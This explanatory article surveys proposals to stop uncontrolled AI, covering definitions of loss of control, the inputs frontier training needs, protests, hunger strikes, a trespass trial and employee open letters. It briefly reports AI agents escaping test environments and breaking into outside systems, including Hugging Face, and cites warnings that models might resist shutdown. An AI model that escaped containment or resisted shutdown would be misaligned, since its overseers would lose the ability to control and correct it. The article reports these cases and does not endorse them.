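# Proposals to stop uncontrolled AI through government action or confrontation with AI companies, and their practical limits

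## What uncontrolled AI is and what it takes to stop it

Uncontrolled AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts against the intentions of its operators (the companies or governments that train, host or run it) and that nobody can reliably correct. The term also covers the development of systems likely to become uncontrolled. Proposals to stop it range from hunger strikes to a treaty between the United States and China, and support for them has grown quickly. In 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature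 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite both statements in support of a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours a halt.

Lawmakers and scientists more often write "loss of control", but they define it differently. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), control is lost when humans can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the system must be outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions and proposed a scale with three levels. Deviation, the lowest, does some harm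 but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

Most of the argument about stopping AI concerns the top of that scale, but the evidence so far comes from lower down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet escape control as it defines this. Since July 2026, leading companies have disclosed cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments and into outside systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the evidence as a sign of particular abilities that a system would need to cause a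 full loss of control, but not as proof that current systems could cause one.

### Three different targets

Someone who wants to "stop AI" may mean a system already acting outside human control, a company training stronger systems, or a state programme. Proposals often don't distinguish between these, although a measure that works on one may have no effect on another.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that runs on chips in a data centre. To stop a runaway model, somebody has to find every machine running a copy and cut off the power, the network connection or the accounts through which it acts. A ban on training new models would not stop one that is already running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats the power to restrict training as separate from the power to restrict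 inference, which is the running of a finished model. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, copy and run, are the hardest to stop because their developers cannot recall them.

A company is easier to pressure. It has directors, staff, investors, landlords and a registered address, and a court can issue an injunction against it (an order to do something or to stop doing it). But the company's most dangerous system may not exist yet, so anyone who wants to stop it must persuade a judge, a legislature or the company's own board to act on a forecast.

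State programmes offer few or none of these points of leverage. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, describes military projects with classified budgets, whose progress rival intelligence services try to judge from factory lines and parades. A protest that might embarrass a chief executive has no obvious target in a secret programme. In practice the pressure has to come from inside the government or from another state. The line between company and state is also blurred. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes how China can fold civilian AI firms directly into its military modernisation, and the US military also has an AI acceleration strategy. A government that bans private development may therefore be restraining its own suppliers, or may exempt them.

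### What it takes to make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developers begin by collecting and cleaning an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train a neural network on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Finally, they connect it to other software, release it or use it in-house, and keep updating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of assembling the resources for a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

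Compute is the computing work this takes, or the chips that do it. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues use figures of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which is also open-weight. Several proposals would set legal limits in FLOP.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that "effective" compute has grown about tenfold a year over the past decade. This measure includes better algorithms as well as more hardware. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the paper rounds down to ten.

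Algorithmic progress matters a good deal for anyone hoping to halt AI by restricting hardware. If the world's stock of chips froze tomorrow and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same chips would do nine times as much work after two years. A freeze would probably slow that improvement, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. But AI will keep improving under a halt that doesn't also cover research.

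AI development depends on a few physical inputs from a small number of suppliers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has told investors it depends on advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan and on computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and that access to electricity and water could also become a problem. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, a direct rival, and will pay it up to $120.5 billion under agreements running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A campaigner who blocks a building site, or an official who withholds an export licence, is therefore restricting an input that a developer cannot quickly replace, though the developer may be able to rent the same thing elsewhere.

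Money is an input mainly because it buys the others. Anthropic's computing bill in 2025 was $7.33 billion, well over half its operating expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors and customers supply the money and can in principle withdraw it. Companies mostly start with legal permission, another input, and keep it until a statute, court order, planning decision or export control (a rule requiring government permission before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals) removes it.

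That leaves the researchers, who can strike, resign or report what they see, though their leverage may be shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, with humans still choosing which problems to work on. The end point of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the process can involve many AI agents, human staff and data centres, not just a single program rewriting its own code, so long as each round of improvements adds to the capacity for the next. If recursive self-improvement began, a walkout by human researchers would stop much less than it would today.

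Many people expect such a loop to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that an executive order by President Trump requires federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", so a federal document about "SI" may be about an ordinary office chatbot.

### Who builds it, and the quarrel over stopping

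In November 2026 a coalition of nonprofit groups sued five companies to block their development of AI models. The plaintiffs allege that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. These are broadly the main American operators, while Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are among the most prominent in China.

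The complaint has a technical basis, because a model's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than code that engineers write line by line. This process sets hundreds of billions of weights or more, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can read a model's goals from those weights or edit the weights by hand to give it different goals. Developers can train against bad behaviour they have seen, but that does not tell them what the model will do in a new situation.

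The companies say much of this themselves. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might "resist shutdown", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such warnings should not be given too much weight, because companies going public have to disclose risks and have an interest in listing every one they can think of. Still, Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 for SpaceX according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Executives have also given stronger warnings where securities law did not require them. In remarks collected by Scher and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human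 civilization" at 10 to 25%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Such percentages are personal guesses, since there is no past record from which to calculate them.

Amodei nonetheless builds the technology, for roughly the same reasons as most people who want development to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and that refusing to build it would either deprive people of these benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. Amodei wants development to slow down but not to stop altogether. The US government is more optimistic, and promises "limitless opportunities" in its renaming order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Other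 sceptics of a halt doubt that AI will have such large effects. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that even human-level AI would be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt.

Much of the disagreement is about whether building AI carefully reduces the risk enough. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and hold back their models. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, however careful they are, and that the only acceptable course is to wait. They admit that waiting would mean losing benefits and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry.

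### Four conditions for a halt

Even if people agreed to stop, a halt would work only if someone had the authority to order it, it covered everyone able to do the work, others noticed breaches, and it lasted long enough to matter.

A halt requires authority over everyone it is meant to stop. A chief executive can stop one company's training run, and a national legislature can stop every company within its borders, but neither can give orders to a foreign army. Somebody must also have the power to decide when the halt begins, what would end it and who settles disputes. Anthropic lists all three among the things a credible pause has to specify.

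Opposed camps largely agree that one laboratory stopping alone would accomplish little. Anthropic argues that it would mainly change which laboratory leads. As a company with rivals, Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but Scher and colleagues, who want a halt and sell no models, reach the same conclusion. They hold that an effective halt must extend to all countries. Similarly, stopping a runaway system would require stopping every running copy.

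The two differ on detection, at least in emphasis. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Both can be right, because inspectors might find a large data centre but miss a small team with a better algorithm.

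How long a halt needs to last depends on its purpose. A few weeks might be enough to repair a security flaw. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose could have to last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. If a halt doesn't cover every developer, it is useful for roughly the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the capability at which the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would be around six months if the United States paused alone.

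A hypothetical case shows how the conditions interact. Alder is the world's leading AI developer, and Birch, in another country, is six months behind. On 1 January a court orders Alder to stop training stronger models. Alder obeys, and weekly inspections of its data centres would soon reveal any breach. The court has the authority it needs over Alder, but its order does not apply to Birch, which continues at its usual pace. Birch has a model as strong as Alder's by 1 July and a stronger one by August.

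The order has delayed progress. The best model in the world on 1 July is no better than the best one on 1 January, whereas without the order Alder would have been six months further on. The actual delay could be shorter, since Alder's researchers may take jobs at Birch and Birch can use the chips Alder no longer rents. It could also be longer, if Birch had been keeping up by training its models on the outputs of Alder's and now has nothing better to copy. Either way, by August the lead has passed from Alder to Birch, which the court cannot order to stop.

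## Protests, hunger strikes and blockades

Protesters have no authority over AI companies, so they have to influence people who do. In theory, direct action, such as marches, sit-ins, blockades and hunger strikes, does this in steps. Protesters disrupt a company's business or make a visible sacrifice, journalists report it, and readers start to think about a danger they had ignored. Employees then grow uneasy about their work, executives worry about the company's reputation, or legislators notice that voters care. Even then, nothing stops until someone with authority acts, such as a chief executive who agrees to a pause or a parliament that passes a law.

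Until recently, few people who were worried about AI protested. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes advocates who worked mostly behind the scenes, in jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Some turned to marches and hunger strikes in the past two years.

A blockade could also disrupt AI development directly by keeping staff out of their offices. Stop AI, a Californian protest group, writes in its manifesto that a small group could "very easily" halt development by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. This is hard to believe for offices, because engineers can work from home and training runs continue in distant data centres even when an office is blocked. One of the group's organisers made a more modest claim in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, before a sit-in in October 2024. The organiser expected a blockade to be a nuisance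 to OpenAI and to draw attention, but thought that stopping AI would then require many other communities to restrict its data, labour, uses and hardware.

### What the groups want

Three groups with similar names organise most of the protests about losing control of AI. They differ in how much AI development they want to stop and in whether they will break the law.

PauseAI wants a pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. Anyone who joins its marches accepts its *Protesters Code of Conduct*, which requires non-violence and compliance with local and national laws. The group also lobbies. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch took part in a weekend event at which Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the EU's code of practice could extend to AI that companies use only in-house. Several attendees later met their own representatives.

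Stop the AI Race, led by the film-maker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, has a single demand, a conditional pause. It wants the chief executive of every major AI developer to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models if all the other major developers credibly do the same. This precise demand has won some support. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that a march against AI in general would not have been worth joining.

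A promise to stop if every other developer credibly does the same is easy for an executive to make, and it removes the usual excuse that a rival would overtake. But it is easy to make because it may never take effect. If five developers make the promise and a sixth refuses, all six carry on. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "credibly", which means finding a way to check on laboratories in China as well as California.

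Stop AI wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, meaning that its members break the law openly and accept arrest. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), two of its founders met through PauseAI and left because that group does not allow such tactics. In its manifesto, Stop AI asks governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, starting with any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That first step alone would miss DeepSeek-R1, which took less than half as much computation to train. The group then proposes lowering the limit to 10¹² FLOP, which a computer running at a trillion operations a second completes in one second. This would outlaw nearly every neural network in use. The group seems to have confused an amount of computation with a speed, since it compares the limit with the speed of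 an IBM machine from 2011.

### Hunger strikes and marches since 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. A few days later, Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi stopped within about a week, after fainting and on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter stopped after 30 days.

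If a hunger strike works, it does so by making one identifiable person look responsible for another's suffering, not by obstructing anything, so the demand needs to be something that person could grant. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for a step that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might agree to within weeks. He settled on the conditional pause. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic's Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology.

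Business Insider and The Verge covered the hunger strikes, but neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded, Morgan writes. Trazzi said that a colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter. The closest thing to a concession came in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Hassabis about a collective pause and he answered, "I think so", according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). This fell short of the public commitment the strikers wanted, and there is no sign that their fasting prompted his answer.

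Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported that nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI in March 2026, and that Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. A second march, on 11 July, went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cited the San Francisco Chronicle for its lower figure. Financial Express also reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had replied directly to the group's demand. Dozens marched on 17 September and ended at San Francisco's City Hall, where they asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco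 over AI safety fears* (2026).

London's marches have grown faster. About 300 people joined one in February 2026, which PauseAI UK called the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. The group's march on 21 November drew roughly 1,000, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026). Two weeks later, another group, Pull the Plug, drew hundreds more with the support of Amnesty International and other organisations, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

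Pull the Plug's marchers wanted "people-led regulation", and many had come to oppose data centres near their homes. On 10 August, more than 30 students with similar concerns occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry after two hours. The organisers, who included the climate group Sunrise Movement, complained about jobs, water and the industry's spending on elections. Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026) describes the sit-in as part of a campaign across more than 20 states to make politicians "Dump Big Tech".

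Alliances like these attract more people than the extinction argument has on its own. They also make it easier for a government to satisfy protesters without stopping AI development. A minister could promise cleaner data centres and a bigger role for the public while still letting companies train the most powerful models.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters. Some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). Later that day, members of Stop AI blocked the front doors. Police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter, and then formed a line across the entrance (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026).

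Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic's research staff in September, attended the rally. The theory predicts converts like Coxon, but Coxon's stated reason for leaving was the conduct of AI's leaders, and nothing connects the resignation to an earlier protest. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the campaign group Evitable, doubted that the demonstrations would influence many of the remaining staff. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, Krueger said some had become too accepting of the company's approach.

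Four days after the rally, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike at the same building. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that it reached its tenth day on 2 December. Callender wants Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and print warnings on its products. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. Callender thinks a fast of 40 days or more would be "bad press" for the company. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* also reports a request that Californians phone their governor and ask for a legislative session on the subject.

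A board seems unlikely to accept that list, since doing so would amount to closing the business. The demands are so large that the company has no small concession to offer and the striker has no obvious point at which to stop, while the medical danger rises every day. In the forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, which followed Reichstadter's strike, one critic argued that such protests mainly reach people who already agree and encourage others to harm themselves. Another commenter replied that people in those circles dismiss hunger strikes too quickly. The claim about limited reach seems overstated given the press coverage, but the concern about self-harm applies whether or not the tactic works.

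### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

OpenAI has responded to blockades by calling the police. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of its headquarters and sat in front of it. Officers answering OpenAI's 911 call told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, and the police cited them and cut the chain, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

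Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher in her sixties, was the first of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. The prosecution brought four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot.

Stop AI had wanted a trial. Under the plan in its organiser's 2024 account, members would block the gate, get arrested, return to the gate on release, and eventually plead necessity in court. The necessity defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, as when someone breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. The organiser hoped that a win would leave the group free to go on blocking OpenAI's doors. That was optimistic, because an acquittal would not have bound later juries or stopped the police from clearing the entrance.

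California's standard jury instructions require a defendant who claims necessity to prove six things, each as more likely than not: that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil; that they had no adequate legal alternative; that the act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided; that they actually believed the act was necessary; that a reasonable person would have believed it too; and that they had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

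A protester at an AI company who pleads necessity could probably show sincere belief, and chaining a door creates little danger compared with human extinction. The other requirements are harder to meet. An emergency usually has to be imminent, and even worried experts disagree by years about when AI might become uncontrollable. Legal alternatives were also available, such as protesting on the pavement. The existence of such alternatives has made American courts sceptical of political protesters who plead necessity. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused the defence to people who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador. It reasoned that blocking one thing to change another does not itself prevent the harm, and that appealing to Congress is always a legal alternative. That ruling did not bind the San Francisco court, but its reasoning applies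 closely to protesters who lock an office door.

The defence tried to put OpenAI's own warnings before the jury. In November 2025 an investigator served a subpoena on Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on stage at a public event. A court quashed it in December. Kaufmyn still planned to argue necessity when the trial opened in 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who has long warned about advanced AI, testified for her as an expert witness. Neither the District Attorney's statement nor press reports of the verdict make clear whether the judge let the jurors consider necessity.

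The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. She told reporters that Russell's testimony had led her to expect a different verdict. Her lawyer said the judge, Michael Begert, then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that her lawyer planned to challenge the stay-away order.

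The blockade did very little to stop AI, since the door stayed shut only until police arrived and cut a chain. It worked somewhat better as publicity, though Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to answer the group's press release for the opening of the trial. In response to these results, Stop AI has begun to demonstrate at City Hall. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," Kaufmyn said of the city's legislators. She hopes to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, whom she has known for years. But a city has little say over training runs, most of which take place in data centres far away, so even a sympathetic board could do little more than pass the demand on to the state or federal government.

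### What research on protest movements suggests

Stop AI bases its strategy on the work of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or secede. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population was actively taking part. Stop AI plans to reach that share in the United States.

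That would take about 12 million people, or 30,000 times the higher estimate of turnout at the July march. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising, and has warned against treating the figure as a law. The figure also comes from campaigns against dictators, who fall when soldiers and officials drawn from the protesting population stop obeying. Those campaigns are a poor guide to protests against an AI company, which needs only the cooperation of a few thousand well-paid employees and its suppliers.

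The manifesto's other example is Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads. Stop AI says the group won an end to new oil and gas licences with far less than 1% of the population. Britain's Labour Party did promise to issue no new licences, and it won the 2024 election. It is unclear how much the roadblocks contributed, because Labour had other reasons for the policy and often criticised the group. Waging Nonviolence (2025) makes a similar argument about Extinction Rebellion, crediting the group's disruption of central London in 2019 with Parliament's adoption of the term "climate emergency". The timing is consistent with that claim, but Parliament's motion was not binding.

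In *Agenda Seeding*, Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Wasow compared counties near protests with similar counties further away, and tracked newspaper coverage and speeches in Congress. Non-violent protest pushed civil rights up the agenda, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, and the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in nearby counties. Violent protest had the opposite effect. Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, to estimate that violence in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

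These are large effects for a movement without much power. But civil rights marchers were asking for rights they lacked, and the televised brutality against them helped persuade viewers. When an AI company leaves a hunger striker alone on the pavement, there is much less to show on television.

Experiments suggest that disruptive tactics can both hurt and help a movement. In six experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people read about protests of varying severity, and blocked roads and vandalism lowered support for the movement responsible. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 participants to test how such tactics affect other groups in the same movement. When one group used radical tactics, people gave more support to a moderate group with the same cause, because it looked reasonable by comparison. This result,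 called a positive radical flank effect, did not occur when a group had a radical agenda but did not use radical tactics.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by less than three percentage points. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so other causes cannot be ruled out.

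If the same happened with AI, Stop AI's arrests might help PauseAI even while harming Stop AI. That depends on enough people hearing about the protests and telling the two groups apart, which their similar names make harder. When Just Stop Oil appeared, Britain already had well-known environmental groups with millions of sympathisers. AI safety has nothing comparable yet.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

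Campaigners have sometimes stopped a technology, at least in places. In February 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in West Germany. Police removed them, thousands returned, and the utility never built the plant. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 occupiers in 1977. The owners started running one of the two planned reactors in 1990, after they had cancelled the other and the main owner had gone bankrupt. France built dozens of reactors despite large protests, including one where a police grenade killed a demonstrator.

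Herbert Kitschelt (1986) compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany and explained their differences mainly by the political system. Where courts, regulators and local governments could hold up a project, opponents used them to add years of delay, which is ruinous for a plant financed with borrowed money. The French state was centralised enough to continue despite opposition. With only four countries, the study cannot measure the size of protest's effect, and rising costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also damaged the industry.

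The campaign against genetically modified crops exploited a different weak point, the competition among European supermarkets for the same shoppers. Once a few supermarkets had removed modified ingredients in the late 1990s, the others had good reason to follow, as Rachel Schurman (2004) argued in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace volunteers of criminal damage after they had cut down a field of modified maize. Yet farmers elsewhere kept planting, and the world's area of modified crops grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019.

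The histories of protest against nuclear power and modified crops are fairly encouraging for someone who wants to limit AI in one country. Like a nuclear plant, a data centre needs land, power and permits, so a determined town can delay it. But a company can train a frontier model wherever it finds chips and electricity. Europe could also fall behind on modified maize without endangering itself, which may not be true of AI. People who fear uncontrolled AI need a halt everywhere, and protesters did not achieve that against nuclear power or modified crops.

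### Threats and violence

Sam Kirchner, another of Stop AI's founders, had objected to the group's move away from its starkest warnings. Morgan reports that in November 2025 Kirchner demanded access to the group's money and hit its leader, Matthew Hall, several times in the head when Hall refused. According to Hall, Kirchner said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but the group expelled him. He then disappeared and missed a court date. A member of Stop AI called the police, worried that he might threaten people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat. Nobody in the group had seen him since he disappeared when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, and she appealed to him at her press conference to get in touch.

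Both groups reacted quickly. Stop AI described the incident publicly and reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence. At a vigil in December, its members prayed for everyone's safety, including that of AI companies' employees. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and stressed that it had no connection with him. In a later essay, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI acknowledged that some frightened people have lost faith in democratic means, and called violence fundamentally unacceptable.

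The moral case against violence holds even if the danger from AI is great. An attacker would do certain harm to a particular person to try to prevent an uncertain one, and the attack would almost certainly fail to prevent it. The victim would have had no hearing, and most people who work at AI companies have no power to halt them. Any argument that justified such an attack would also justify one by anyone else who sincerely predicted a catastrophe.

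Violence would also be useless in practice. If an attacker injured a researcher or damaged an office, the model's weights would still exist, colleagues would take over the work, and rival companies would continue theirs. Wasow's results suggest that the public would focus on order and security instead. A halt needs the cooperation of legislators and company employees, who would have good reason to avoid a movement they associated with attacks on people like themselves.

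## Pressure from employees and customers, and companies' own pauses

An AI company's employees have more leverage than protesters outside its offices, because the company needs their skills and they know what its models did in recent tests. Customers can stop paying, and executives can postpone a training run without anyone's permission.

### What staff can withhold

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributed AI researchers' influence mainly to their scarcity. Specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and a company that lost many of them couldn't carry on with a skeleton crew, so refusing their demands was expensive. Demis Hassabis also said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" and advised them to vote with their feet.

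The best-known success in Belfield's history is the campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's part in it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon turned to other contractors, so the protest ended Google's role but did not stop the project. Staff at other companies wrote letters opposing work for American immigration agencies, with less clear results. When Google's staff then discovered a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, two of them complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

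Staff have a milder kind of influence because companies compete to hire them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He reports that those companies then take much more interest in that practice.

Stopping frontier development is a far bigger demand than dropping one contract. The Maven contract was a tiny part of Google's business, while Anthropic and OpenAI have little business apart from their models. Many employees also own shares, so a strike to stop development would put their own savings at risk.

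Belfield thought a growing supply of graduates might weaken researchers' position, but did not consider AI that could do their work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. In 2026, the research group METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed much of the acceleration came from AI, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

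If half the engineers walked out today, the rest could probably keep much of the work going by directing more AI agents. The people who choose the experiments and judge the results would be harder to replace. Leverage may therefore be concentrating in a small group of senior researchers, who are also likely to be the richest and the most committed to the company. This seems to be untested, since there appears to have been no strike over safety at a frontier developer. Employees' inside knowledge should remain valuable for longer than their ability to withhold labor, because automation leaves fewer people who see what the models do.

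### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development done by AI. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

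*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from the letter's first day, lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when Simon Willison wrote about the letter in early August. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, but 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

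Google's staff had opposed their managers over Maven. Managers and staff signed the open letter together, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody threatened to stop working. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this restraint was the letter's strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act.

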